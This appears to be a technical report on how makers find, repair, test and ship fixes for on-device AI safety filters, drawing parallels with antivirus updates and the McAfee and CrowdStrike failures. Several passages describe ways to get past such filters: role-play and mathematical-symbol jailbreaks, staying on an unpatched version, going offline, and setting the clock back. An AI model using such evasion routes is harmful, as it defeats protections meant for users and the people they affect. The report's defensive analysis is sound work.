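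One failed attempt does not show that a version is safe, because language models can produce different answers to the same prompt. If an attack works one time in ten, the maker needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Testing six combinations of hardware and system version in five languages would take 870 attempts, which a script can run in a few hours. Finding a working phone with each old version may take longer, unless the maker has kept a set of them.

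The maker then has to decide how urgent the fix is, which depends on how many devices are exposed and what an attacker gains from each success. The Apple bypass would do little harm in an app that only rewrites text, but much more in one that can read medical data.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) add in *Rapid Response* that quick repairs work best against harm that builds up over many small successful attacks. If a single harmful answer can cause a disaster, even a fast fix may come too late.

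A server operator can also search its logs to see whether anyone is using the attack, but a device maker usually can't. A lack of reports is therefore not a reason for the device maker to wait, and it is safer to assume that someone else has found the attack too.

### Collecting examples and repairing the model

Even one example of a new attack can be enough for a maker to start responding. Peng and colleagues took one successful example from each of six jailbreak methods, had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each, and used the variants to compare five types of repair.

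The best method was to fine-tune the safety model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2, on variants of the original attack examples. This cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. The variants were essential, since the average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 12% when the model trained only on the original examples and 1.3% when it trained with the full set of variants.

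Text-matching rules were another option. Rules based on a single example of each attack method cut the success rate more than 15-fold, but they worked much less well against altered attacks. A rule is quick to write and small to download, so it makes a good stopgap while the maker retrains the model.

Sangfor has since applied a similar approach to a working product. Its safety model has 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for some phones. A typical repair takes about 16 hours:

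| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the attack and gather at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples | 5 hours |
| The system checks the examples and selects from them | 3 hours |
| The safety model trains on eight data-centre graphics processors | 6 hours |
| Extra training, if the first result is not good enough | 8 hours |

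Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. The selection step keeps every example that the current model gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some that it handles well. Leaving out the ones it handles well lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses harmful text or flags harmless text.

The system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were weak in that language. A phone maker that sells worldwide would probably have this problem more often.

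Much of this process would work for a device maker. The 30 examples can come from researchers, forums or internal testers as well as from live traffic. Testing the repair would be harder, because Sangfor built its tests for new threats mainly from real traffic.

A safety model that updates itself on each phone could adapt quickly to some new attacks but miss other harmful content. Yang and colleagues built a safety model with only 137 million parameters that detects unusual prompts and learns from them. It reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two training steps. But when Ming and colleagues tried the method on two new categories of harmful content, the model never started learning, because the texts looked ordinary. Each phone would also end up with a slightly different model, and the maker could not test them all.

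Monthly updates might be enough to keep up with gradual changes. In the last month of Piet and colleagues' data, a detector retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly. However, their smaller model caught 99.7% of jailbreaks when people labelled the new training data and only 94.6% when it learned from its own classifications. A device maker would therefore have to find or write new examples and pay people to label them.

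### Testing, compressing and releasing the fix

Repairing a safety model can easily make it too strict. Sangfor releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The second condition matters because training on a new attack can make a model worse at handling an old one.

Tests need harmless examples that resemble the attack. When people began to disguise harmful requests as role-play, Sangfor's original model already caught 97% of them, but it also blocked 67% of harmless role-play. Once the repairs covered role-play, the figures were 98% and 2%. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed almost all of this improvement.

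False blocks also last longer on a device. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reports that Apple's filter on iOS 27 reacts to the name of the snooker player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. Such a mistake may stay on phones until the next update.

The maker then has to make the model small and fast enough for the device. One way is to store each weight with fewer bits, but this can change the model's decisions.

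Zhang and colleagues measured how compression to about 4 bits per weight affected their safety model for phone agents. The share of violations the model recognised and blocked barely changed, from 71.4% to 71.0%, but the share it allowed through rose from 19.0% to 22.1%. The share of harmless tasks it interrupted fell from 14.3% to 10.5%. The compressed model was more permissive, so the maker should repeat its attack tests on the exact file it will ship.

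The staged rollout can begin only after that. If Apple could have retrained a filter as quickly as Sangfor does, retraining would have taken about one of the 160 days. Faster training would help a device maker much less than faster reporting, testing and release, unless the attack also requires changes to the main model.

### Does publishing a fix help attackers?

Attackers can compare a program before and after a fix, work out which flaw the fix closed, and attack devices that have not installed it.

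AI may make this easier. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests AI agents on 100 such tasks from 53 open-source projects and warns that automation would reduce the skill and time required. In *PoCEvolve* (2026), language models tried to write working demonstrations of flaws from published code fixes, at an average cost of 3 to 25 cents per flaw.

Attackers use flaws that vendors have already fixed. The Hacker News reports that researchers described attacks on Safari and Chrome that relied on old, patched flaws, and that a flaw Apple fixed in May 2024 was then added to a catalogue of exploited flaws.

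How much a fix to a safety model reveals about the attack depends on the form of the fix. Anyone who can read a rule that blocks certain words can see which words used to work. New model weights are much harder to interpret, although people with both versions can still compare the models' answers. Jailbreaks are also easier to reuse than most software exploits, because anyone can copy and paste a prompt.

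But secrecy also has drawbacks. Owners and IT departments can't prioritise a fix they haven't heard of, and app developers can't restrict what a vulnerable model can access. If the attack is already circulating on forums, secrecy mainly keeps the information from the people who need protection.

The case for announcing a fix is weaker when people want to evade the filter on their own phones. If a vendor announces that version 26.4 closes a jailbreak, someone who enjoys using it knows to stay on 26.3. A quiet release may reach more of the phones where people use the jailbreak.

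In most other cases, the maker should promptly say which versions are vulnerable and which update fixes them, and researchers should hold back the working details for a while. With an adoption half-life of 11 days, seven eighths of the devices that will ever update have done so after 33 days. Waiting much longer mainly protects devices that will never update, and those will be exposed whenever the details are published.

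RSAC came close to this by waiting until Apple had shipped its fix. Apple's silence is harder to defend. From April, attackers could read how the bypass worked. Apple added other entries to its security notes as late as 11 May, but the notes still didn't mention the bypass.

Makers can also repair older versions so that publication puts fewer people at risk. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) says that on 1 April Apple offered this update to more devices to protect people still on iOS 18 from a set of web attacks called DarkSword. Phones with automatic updates could then receive the protection without moving to iOS 26.

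### Does a mix of versions slow attackers down?

If every phone runs the same safety model, one successful attack works on all of them. A mix of versions could limit the damage, because an attack tuned to one may fail on another.

Suppose three versions of a safety model each run on a third of phones. An attack always works on the version it was made for and works 20% of the time on the others. If an attacker sends it to every phone, it succeeds on about 47% of them, compared with 100% if they all ran the vulnerable version. But the attacker can still succeed on every phone by making a separate attack for each version and sending all three to everyone, which takes three times the work.

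This example also assumes that the versions have different weaknesses, but successive versions from one maker often share weaknesses. Ming and colleagues tested seven versions of Sangfor's model on the same six threats. The table shows each version's F1 scores, with the first version trained on each threat in bold.

| Threat | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | **97** | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
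| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | **99** | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61 | 71 | 70 | **99** | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 58 | 55 | 60 | **99** | 99 | 98 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 85 | 87 | 87 | **98** | 98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58 | 57 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 69 | **97** |

Before Sangfor trained the model on a threat, every version handled it worse, usually much worse. Someone who wrote a request in mathematical symbols would have a good chance of getting it past any version from v0 to v5. Keeping the older versions in use would not make this attack noticeably harder, and it would bring back weaknesses that v6 no longer has. However, these tests were fixed, and an attack tuned to v6 might still fail on v2.

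Models from different developers vary more. On misinformation that could cause injury, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 55, while that of YuFeng-XGuard, another open model, scored 89. A fleet with two such models might be harder to attack than one with two generations of the same model. But the device maker would have to reproduce each attack on both models and repair both.

Version diversity offers no protection against attackers who can choose the version. Someone who wants to jailbreak a local model can look for a phone with an old version or refuse to update their own, so protection is only as strong as the weakest version still in use. An outsider can't choose which version a victim's phone runs, but can keep sending an old attack in the hope of reaching phones without the fix.

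No one appears to have measured either effect on real phones. The evidence from Sangfor suggests that makers should not count old versions as a defence. Different models may slow down an outsider, as long as the maker keeps them all up to date.

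## What antivirus updates teach about what to update and how often

Antivirus software is the closest precedent for an on-device safety model because it runs on the user's own computer and has to recognise harmful material that attackers keep changing. Antivirus makers have had more than three decades to work out which parts of their products to replace every few hours and which once a month, and researchers have measured some of the results.

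### How a signature works

An antivirus scanner checks files for signatures, which are short patterns found in known viruses, and flags any file that contains one. In the 1990s, a signature was typically 16 to 30 bytes long, while a whole virus was several thousand bytes long, according to *Fighting Computer Viruses* by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues.

A good signature appears in every copy of a virus and almost never in legitimate software. Kephart and colleagues at IBM automated the search for signatures. They counted how often short byte sequences occurred in a large group of legitimate programs, then chose the sequence in the virus that was least likely to occur in a legitimate program. Because virus writers often reuse code, a single 20-byte signature could catch dozens of related viruses, including some previously unseen ones.

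Updates can be small because the signatures are separate from the program that reads them. The maker covers a new virus by adding a line to a list. The scanner ClamAV, for example, sends a short network query to learn the latest version number of each signature file. If its copy is older, it downloads a patch that lists the lines to add and remove. ClamAV (2021) describes an update that removed 10,000 signatures with a patch of about 60 KB, compared with 105 MB for the full file.

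### From posted disks to hourly downloads

Early antivirus makers mailed updates to customers on floppy disks. By 1997, more and more customers wanted them by email, according to *The Update on Updates* (Kaminski, 1997). Kaminski thought makers would have to offer new signatures every day to stay in business, and expected products that fetched and installed their own updates to be the most successful. Kaminski still recommended keeping a copy on disk, because a virus could make a computer unusable.

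In *The Updating Game*, Rosenberger (2004) lists how often experts told people to update their antivirus software: every quarter in 1991, every month in 1996, every week in 1998, every day in 1999 and every hour by 2004. Rosenberger mocks this as an addiction and points out that even constant updates would lag behind new viruses, because antivirus makers needed hours to prepare each update.

But viruses really had begun to spread faster. Securelist's *Antivirus updating*, published by the security company Kaspersky, explains that viruses once took weeks or months to spread widely. In March 1999, the Melissa virus began emailing itself to the contacts of anyone who opened it. In September 2001, Nimda used a flaw in Internet Explorer to start without a click and infected computers around the world within hours. Monthly updates could still protect most people from a virus that travelled on disks,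 but they were too infrequent to protect them from Nimda.

### How quickly makers responded

AV-Test, a German research group, measured how long antivirus makers took to release a working signature after someone first spotted a new virus. Its scripts checked the makers' servers every five minutes. Datamation published the average times for four outbreaks in early 2004. In a post to a security mailing list, Shkesters (2005) quoted the results for 16 worm outbreaks in 2005.

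| Maker | Average response, 2004 | Average response, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 6 hours 51 minutes | 0–2 hours |
| BitDefender | 8 hours 21 minutes | 2–4 hours |
| F-Secure | 9 hours 8 minutes | 2–4 hours |
| Sophos | 12 hours 22 minutes | 2–4 hours |
| Trend Micro | 13 hours 6 minutes | 4–6 hours |
| McAfee | 26 hours 11 minutes | 8–10 hours |
| Symantec | 27 hours 10 minutes | 10–12 hours |

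The median for all 23 products in the 2004 test was about 12 hours. Makers seem to have become faster by 2005, although the two tests covered different viruses. Customers then had to download the new signature. In 2004, many large makers scheduled updates only once or twice a week, though they sometimes released urgent ones sooner.

Antivirus makers gave famous worms priority and took much longer to respond to ordinary malware. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) tested ten antivirus products, all with up-to-date signatures, on malicious files from a collection of 7,220 that spanned a year. On average, the products detected 74% of the files from the last three months, 63% of those from the last month and 60% of those from the last week. A single product took an average of 48 days to detect a new threat.

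Some attacks run for much longer before anyone notices. For *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited software flaws before the public knew about the flaws. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. They report that a typical attack lasted 312 days. According to eWeek, the attacks ranged from 19 days to 30 months.

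Bilge and Dumitras could measure this only because the computers' owners had agreed to share records of the files they downloaded. When antivirus makers later learned to recognise a malicious file, the researchers could look up when it had first appeared.

### What happens when updates stop

Microsoft's 2014 Security Intelligence Report compared infection rates among Windows 8 computers outside company networks. The rate was 0.6% with up-to-date protection, 2.2% with expired protection and 2.4% with none, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software*. Expired protection was therefore associated with a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, about a ninth of the 1.8-point reduction associated with up-to-date protection.

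According to Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired*, 9.3% of these computers had expired protection. New computers often came with a free trial of antivirus software, which kept running after the trial ended but received no new signatures.

An earlier edition of the Security Intelligence Report found that 24% of computers were unprotected and that computers without antivirus software were 5.5 times more likely to be infected (Rains, *Latest Security Intelligence Report Shows 24 Percent of PCs are Unprotected*). Many owners did not know their computers were unprotected. Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) lists expired trials and malware that had switched off the antivirus software among the causes.

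Some malware disables antivirus software, so some computers in these comparisons were unprotected because they were infected. People who let their protection lapse may also take more risks online. Missing updates probably explain only part of the difference in infection rates.

Updates can also fail on computers whose owners want them. ClamAV normally tests new signatures by loading them into memory while the old ones are still in use. In 2021, one set took up more than 1 GB, so the test could fail on a device with less than 2 GB free. The scanner kept running with its old signatures, and updates could keep failing for months if nobody was monitoring them.

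### Asking a server about unknown files

A list of known malware files doesn't help much if attackers make a new file for each victim. *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (Microsoft, 2017) reports that about 96% of the malware files blocked by Microsoft's antivirus software appeared only once, on a single computer. Antivirus makers responded with broader signatures, small machine-learning models on the computer, and server lookups.

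IBM had built a prototype of such a lookup in the 1990s, which Kephart and colleagues describe as an "immune system for cyberspace". Computers sent suspicious programs to a central machine, which usually took less than five minutes to produce a signature and a method of removal.

Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* describes how Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, currently checks suspicious files from the internet. Defender first sends a file's hash to a server. If the hash is not enough to determine whether the file is malicious, Defender locks the file and uploads a copy for further analysis. In many cases, this cuts the response time for new malware from hours to seconds.

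In a case Microsoft described in 2017, a customer downloaded ransomware disguised as a font. Microsoft's server received the query at 03:53:21 and the whole file two seconds later. It returned a signature at 03:53:28, and the computer had removed the file a second later. By default, Defender waits up to 10 seconds for an answer and lets the file run if none arrives.

Oberheide and colleagues tested a similar system in university computer labs for more than six months, with ten antivirus engines running together on a server. In tests on the malware collection, the combined engines detected 98% of the files, compared with 83% for a single engine. The server took an average of 1.3 seconds to analyse a new file, but new files were rare. The computers in a lab ran programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different programs, so stored verdicts were enough for more than 99.8% of the queries.

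### How Microsoft Defender divides its updates

Microsoft Defender still downloads signatures, even though it can query a server. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes how the company updates Defender's software and drivers monthly, after weeks of testing. Microsoft updates the "security intelligence", which includes signatures and other detection logic, several times a day.

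The frequent updates cannot change the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Without this separation, even a small file can do great damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

A computer running Microsoft Defender usually downloads only the changes since its installed version, and Microsoft notes that this download grows as the installed copy ages. By default, Defender counts as out of date after seven days without a successful update. Microsoft also publishes the latest version number and its release time, so anyone can check whether a computer is current. Apple and Google do not appear to publish a similar page for the safety filters in their local models.

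Microsoft (2026) announced that another part of Defender, the sensor that watches for attacks on company computers, would get updates without waiting for the monthly Windows update. The change reached Windows 10 first, in late May 2026. A computer can get these faster updates only if it already has a Windows update from July or August 2025 or later. Makers of safety models should therefore build a fast delivery route before they need it, because devices that miss ordinary updates will also miss the one that enables the fast route.

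### What carries over to safety models

**Attackers adapt.** Rewording a jailbreak is much like changing a few bytes of a virus, so a blocklist of exact phrases will fail quickly, as a list of file hashes does. Rules that match what a family of attacks has in common should last longer, but Peng and colleagues found that they still work less well against altered attacks than a retrained model does.

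**Old copies of both antivirus software and safety models lose value**, but probably not by the same amount. Expired antivirus software was barely better than none, while the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months still caught more than 94% of attacks. The two figures measure different things (infected computers and missed prompts), but they give no reason to assume that a safety model becomes nearly useless after a few missed updates, except against a wholly new kind of attack.

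Lapsed updates go unnoticed because a safety model that has stopped updating still gives verdicts, just as ClamAV keeps scanning with outdated signatures. Antivirus makers can detect a lapse from the age of the signatures, because new ones come out every day. A safety model's age doesn't reveal a lapse, since a six-month-old model may be the newest available. The device should instead record when it last successfully checked for an update, and warn the owner or the app's developer if that was more than, say, 14 days ago.

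Updates on phones can also fail for lack of memory, as they did with ClamAV. If an app loads a new safety model before it unloads the old one, it briefly needs enough memory for both. Developers should test this on the cheapest phone they support.

### What does not carry over

An antivirus signature detects only the viruses that contain it, while a safety model can generalise and catch a harmful request that resembles nothing on a list. Antivirus products can also do this to some extent. In the 2004 test, five of the 23 products caught one of the viruses without any update. Good generalisation can matter more than fast updates because it also protects devices that never update.

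Generalisation makes it harder for the maker of a safety model to know what a version covers. An antivirus maker can check whether a definition file contains the signature for a particular virus, but the maker of a safety model has to test the attack against each version.

Retraining a safety model is also riskier than adding a virus signature. A new signature can cause false blocks, but the other signatures don't change, so the scanner still catches every virus it caught before. The antivirus maker mainly has to check the new signature against legitimate files. Retraining can change the model's verdict on any input, so the maker has to repeat all earlier tests.

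The updates also differ in size. Even the compact Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 is 440 MB, more than 7,000 times the size of ClamAV's 60 KB patch. Sending only the differences may not help much, because retraining a whole model usually changes most of its weights a little.

An adapter avoids this problem. Suppose a layer of the model has a matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, or about 4.2 million. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, 2,048 × 16 and 16 × 2,048. Together they have 65,536 weights, one sixty-fourth as many as the full matrix. If a model with a billion weights consisted entirely of such matrices, its adapter would have about 16 million weights and take up about 31 MB at two bytes each.

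Almost everyone who installs antivirus software wants it to work, but a phone's owner may want to defeat the phone's safety model, for instance by going offline to avoid a server check.

### How often to release updates

If a maker releases updates on a fixed schedule, a finished fix waits, on average, half the time between releases. The table adds this wait to the time needed to produce the fix. The 12-hour figure comes from the antivirus median in 2004, and the 30-day figure is an assumption for a safety-model maker that is slow to learn of attacks.

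| Release schedule | Total if the fix takes 12 hours | Total if the fix takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15.5 days | 45 days |
| Every week | 4 days | 33.5 days |
| Every day | 1 day | 30.5 days |
| Every hour | 12.5 hours | 30 days |

Moving from weekly to hourly releases saves about 3.5 days in both columns. That is 87% of the antivirus maker's delay but only 10% of the other maker's, so the other maker's effort would probably be better spent on finding attacks sooner or building fixes faster. The release schedule makes even less difference when an attack goes unnoticed for 312 days.

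Devices that check for updates at fixed intervals add a similar delay. A maker gains little from releasing a fix within the hour if phones check once a week. A daily check for a small file is a reasonable default for a safety model, with extra releases for urgent attacks.

### Which parts to make quick to change

A maker can follow the antivirus approach by keeping small, changeable parts outside the safety model. The sizes and times in this table are rough estimates, and the times assume the maker already knows what to change.

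| Part | Size | Time to prepare and deliver | Devices it can reach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of phrases, links or file hashes | 1 KB to 1 MB | Hours | Any that run the app and go online | Blocks harmless uses of a listed phrase |
| Text normalisation table | 1 to 100 KB | Hours to a day | Any that run the app and go online | Damages ordinary text in some languages |
| Threshold | A few bytes | Hours | Any that run the app and go online | Changes the verdict on every borderline input |
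| Prompt or policy text | 1 to 10 KB | Hours to days | Those with a model that follows instructions | Changes behaviour in unexpected ways |
| Adapter | 10 to 200 MB | Days to weeks | Those with the exact model it was made for | Can change any verdict |
| Full safety model | 100 MB to several GB | Weeks to months | Those with enough storage, memory and bandwidth | Can change any verdict; many devices may not finish the download |

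Text normalisation undoes disguises before the safety model processes the text, for example by removing invisible characters or turning "b0mb" back into "bomb". One new rule can defeat a trick that works on many words. But a rule that always turns the Cyrillic letter "с" into the Latin "c" would corrupt ordinary Russian text, so the maker has to test each change in every language it supports.

Lowering the blocking threshold helps only if the safety model already gives the attack a somewhat high score. Suppose the model blocks texts that score above 0.8. If a new attack scores 0.7, lowering the threshold to 0.65 stops it immediately, but no practical threshold would stop an attack that scores 0.1. A lower threshold also blocks more harmless texts. If the rate of false blocks rises from 0.1% to 1%, someone who sends 50 texts a day goes from one false block every 20 days to one every two days.

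Developers can change an app's prompts without releasing a new version if the prompts are not built into the app. Apple suggests that an app fetch its current prompts from the developer's server when it starts and store them for offline use. The developer can try a new prompt on a small group of users first. Developers can update their own safety instructions this way, but not Apple's filters or the refusals that Apple trained into its model.

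A stopgap rule can more than halve the exposure to a new attack. Suppose a retrained model is ready after 30 days and spreads with a half-life of 11 days. Leaving aside devices that never update, the average device gets it after about 46 days. Suppose also that a rule that stops 60% of the attacks is ready after one day and spreads with a half-life of one day. The average device gets the rule after about 2.4 days, and from then until the new model arrives, only 40% of the attacks get through. The exposure is equivalent to about 2.4 + 0.4 × 43.5 ≈ 20 days without protection, instead of 46.

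The small files have to work with every model version still in use. A score of 0.7 from version 3 may not mean the same thing as 0.7 from version 4, so each version needs its own threshold. ClamAV tests its signature files on a wide range of supported scanner versions before it releases them, and a maker of safety models should do the same with its rules. Each small file should also completely replace the previous one. A phone that has been offline for six months then needs only one download, and the maker does not have to support every combination of old rules and old models.

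Rules accumulate unless someone removes them. ClamAV (2025) announced that it would retire signatures that no longer matched current threats, and expected this to shrink its main file from 163 MB to about 80 MB and its daily file from 62 MB to about 22 MB. It watches for old malware and restores the signatures if attackers start using it again. A maker of local safeguards can't watch for old attacks this way, so it should keep examples of each attack and remove a rule only when every model version still in use catches those examples without the rule. Old rules therefore have to stay on the list while models that need them are in use, even if the list is otherwise up to date.

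The full model can change much less often than the small parts, since the detectors that Piet and colleagues tested got worse only slowly at catching familiar jailbreaks. Releasing a new safety model every three to six months seems a sensible starting point, with an extra release when the small parts cannot stop a serious attack. A safety model that reads the main model's internal activations also needs a new version whenever the main model changes.

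### Server lookups and private messages

Downloading a blocklist or a prompt reveals to the server that a device exists and which version it is requesting. A lookup also reveals something about what the user is reading or writing. Makers can adopt downloads without giving up the privacy of a local check, but lookups are harder to justify.

Antivirus lookups work well partly because many people run the same programs, so the server that Oberheide and colleagues tested could almost always reuse an old verdict. Private messages and photographs are mostly unique, so the server would rarely have an old verdict to reuse and would need the content itself to judge it. Even for programs, Oberheide and colleagues warned that law firms and many home users might not accept having their files sent elsewhere. People are likely to object more strongly to sending an intimate picture or an end-to-end encrypted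 message.

Defender consults its server only about suspicious files. A safety model could similarly query a server only when its confidence is low. But those cases may be among the most private, such as a nude picture that might show a child. The method would also miss attacks that the local model labels harmless with high confidence.

Links, phone numbers and widely shared files suit lookups better because many people receive identical copies. The device can also check an item without revealing exactly which one it is. It sends only the first two bytes of the item's hash, the server returns every listed hash that begins with them, and the device makes the final comparison. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so with a million items on the list, each answer would contain about 15 hashes. The server's operator could still sometimes guess the item. A scammer can get past this check by using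 a new link for each victim, as malware writers do with files.

For anything else, the device should ask the user before it sends content to a server, and the maker has to decide what happens when the server doesn't answer. Defender lets a file run once the waiting period ends, which suits an owner who wants to keep working. If a child-protection filter did the same, a teenager could get round it by switching the phone to flight mode, so the filter should fall back on the local model's verdict.

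## Releasing an update safely

A maker that can update every device within hours can also break every device within hours. The security companies McAfee and CrowdStrike both crashed large numbers of their customers' computers this way, with routine updates to detection rules. A careful over-the-air release has seven steps, each of which prevents a particular failure:

1. The maker signs the package, so that devices reject files from anyone else.
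2. The maker publishes metadata that lists the current version, so that nobody can pass off an old version as the newest.
3. The maker sends a delta, which contains only the differences from the installed version, so that devices with slow connections can finish the download.
4. The device installs the new copy beside the old one, so that an interrupted installation does no damage.
5. The device checks the new copy's health, so that it does not come to depend on a broken one.
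6. The device switches to the new copy all at once, so that it never runs a mixture of two versions.
7. The maker widens a staged rollout, so that a fault the tests missed reaches only a few devices at first.

### Proving that an update is genuine and current

A signature shows who made a file, but not whether it is the newest version. Someone who controls a Wi-Fi network could answer a phone's update request with last year's safety model, which still has a valid signature. This is called a rollback attack in The Update Framework (TUF), a public design for secure software updates. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same outdated metadata, so the phone never detects that a newer version exists.

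Work on TUF began in late 2009. It grew out of research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux. The Update Framework divides the metadata among four signed files:

| File | Contents | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that devices should trust for the other files | A stolen key, which the maker can replace |
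| Targets | The hash and size of each file on offer | Altered files, and endless downloads that fill up a device |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Combinations that the maker never offered together |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, signed again at regular intervals | Indefinite freezes |

The snapshot is useful for safety models because their parts depend on each other. Without it, an attacker could pair the weights of version 5 with the thresholds of version 4 if one team signs the model and another signs the thresholds.

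The maker should keep the root and targets keys offline and can require several people to sign. The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server because an automated process uses it. Someone who stole this key could hide new updates for a while but could not make a device install anything.

TUF can't force an update through, since anyone who controls the connection can block it. But its metadata expires, so the device can tell when its information is out of date. Until it can update, the device should keep using the safety model it has.

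Uptane, an update framework for road vehicles, uses the same four roles but divides the work between two repositories, as the chip maker Renesas explains. The image repository holds all the software the manufacturer has approved, signed with offline keys. The director repository uses online keys to sign the instructions for each update. A vehicle computer that checks both will reject unapproved software even if an attacker has stolen the director's keys. This arrangement would also suit a phone maker that sends different safety models to different hardware.

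Expiry dates work only if the device has the correct date. Uptane therefore recommends giving each vehicle computer a secure source of time as soon as it has power. Phones need one too, because a teenager could otherwise set the clock back to keep old metadata valid.

### Installing the new copy beside the old one

Many Android phones have two sets of system partitions, known as slots. The phone runs from one slot and writes the update to the other. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes the process:

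1. The phone marks the unused slot as unbootable, so that it cannot start from a half-written system.
2. It downloads the update and writes the new system to that slot.
3. It reads the new system back and compares its hashes with the expected ones.
4. It makes the new slot active and starts from it at the next restart.
5. It checks the new system again and marks the slot as successful. If the new system fails to start after several attempts, the phone returns to the old slot.

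A delta produces the right result only if the installed copy exactly matches the one the maker expected. The hash check catches any mismatch, and the phone can then request the full package. Phones can also write the update straight to the unused slot as it arrives, which takes only about 100 KiB of temporary storage. According to aospbooks, an unofficial guide to Android's code, a variant available since Android 11 saves more space by storing only the changed blocks instead of a full second system.

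An app can download version 5 of its safety model while keeping version 4, check the new file's hash, then load the model and run it on a few dozen texts with known verdicts. This test can reveal faults that a hash check cannot, such as an intact file that gives wrong answers on one phone's graphics processor. If the new model passes, the app changes a single setting that selects the model, its thresholds and its rules together.

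Android sets a low standard for a healthy system. Before an update, the phone marks its current slot as successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because the phone can still receive new software that fixes the problem. A safety model's health check should test much more, but most importantly it should confirm that the device can receive the next update. McAfee and CrowdStrike both released files that left devices unable to do so.

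### McAfee's definition file, April 2010

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released virus definition file 5958 to catch the W32/Wecorl.a virus. The file also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows file that many programs need. Computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3 restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Less than five hours after the release, McAfee said it had removed the definition file from its download servers for corporate users (Krebs on Security, 2010).

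Barry McPherson, McAfee's executive in charge of support, said that a recent change to the test environment had let the file through, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010). 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010) reports that a McAfee engineer later told customers a colleague had changed the test environment to match the computers of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored the standard set-up.

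The fault apparently appeared only when a scan setting that was off by default had been turned on, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010). A test on computers with default settings might therefore have missed it too.

McAfee said the faulty update affected less than half of one percent of its business customers but refused to say how many computers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports guesses as high as 300,000, which is half of one percent of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update*, one US multinational reportedly had 50,000 PCs restarting. A computer-forensics executive expected each manual repair to take about 30 minutes, so repairing 300,000 computers would have taken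 150,000 hours.

Bruneau (2010) noted in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that McAfee's tool for managing company computers seems to have spread the file faster. The tool could not deliver the repair to computers that had lost their network connection. McAfee also had no quick way to withdraw a file once other servers had copied it.

According to the engineer, McAfee planned three rounds of testing before each release, automatic checks on changes to the test environment, and a list of critical system files that the scanner should never flag. The company also offered to test updates on copies of customers' setups. A safety model could have a similar list of harmless texts that it must never block, such as the phone's emergency messages.

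Customers could also protect themselves by installing each update a few hours late, though 404 Tech Support asks what would happen if everybody did that. Someone has to install the update first, and in a staged rollout the maker chooses a small group to do so.

### CrowdStrike's content update, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects company computers with a program called a sensor. CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company did not release its Rapid Response Content, the small rule files it sent out to deal with new threats, in stages.

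CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor version released in February 2024, which introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first rules of this type all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that did use the 21st field. Its checking tool approved the rule because it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. The sensor read past the end of its list, and because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed.

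CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, it had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were back online. If CrowdStrike had started with a random 1% of its customers' computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

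CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of the list before it reads a value, and the company now tests every field with a non-wildcard value. It releases rule files in stages and waits after each stage, and customers can choose when to receive them.

A safety model could have a fault much like the wildcard one. If a maker added a rule for Hindi but ran all its tests in English, the new rule would never be used until it reached customers. Earlier successful releases would be little evidence that the new rule was safe, since CrowdStrike had released four rules of the new type without trouble before the faulty one.

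A faulty safety model is less likely to stop a phone from starting, but it could make an app crash every time it opens. If the app loads the model before checking for updates, it would then never download the fix. An app should check for updates first, and return to the old model after two or three failed starts.

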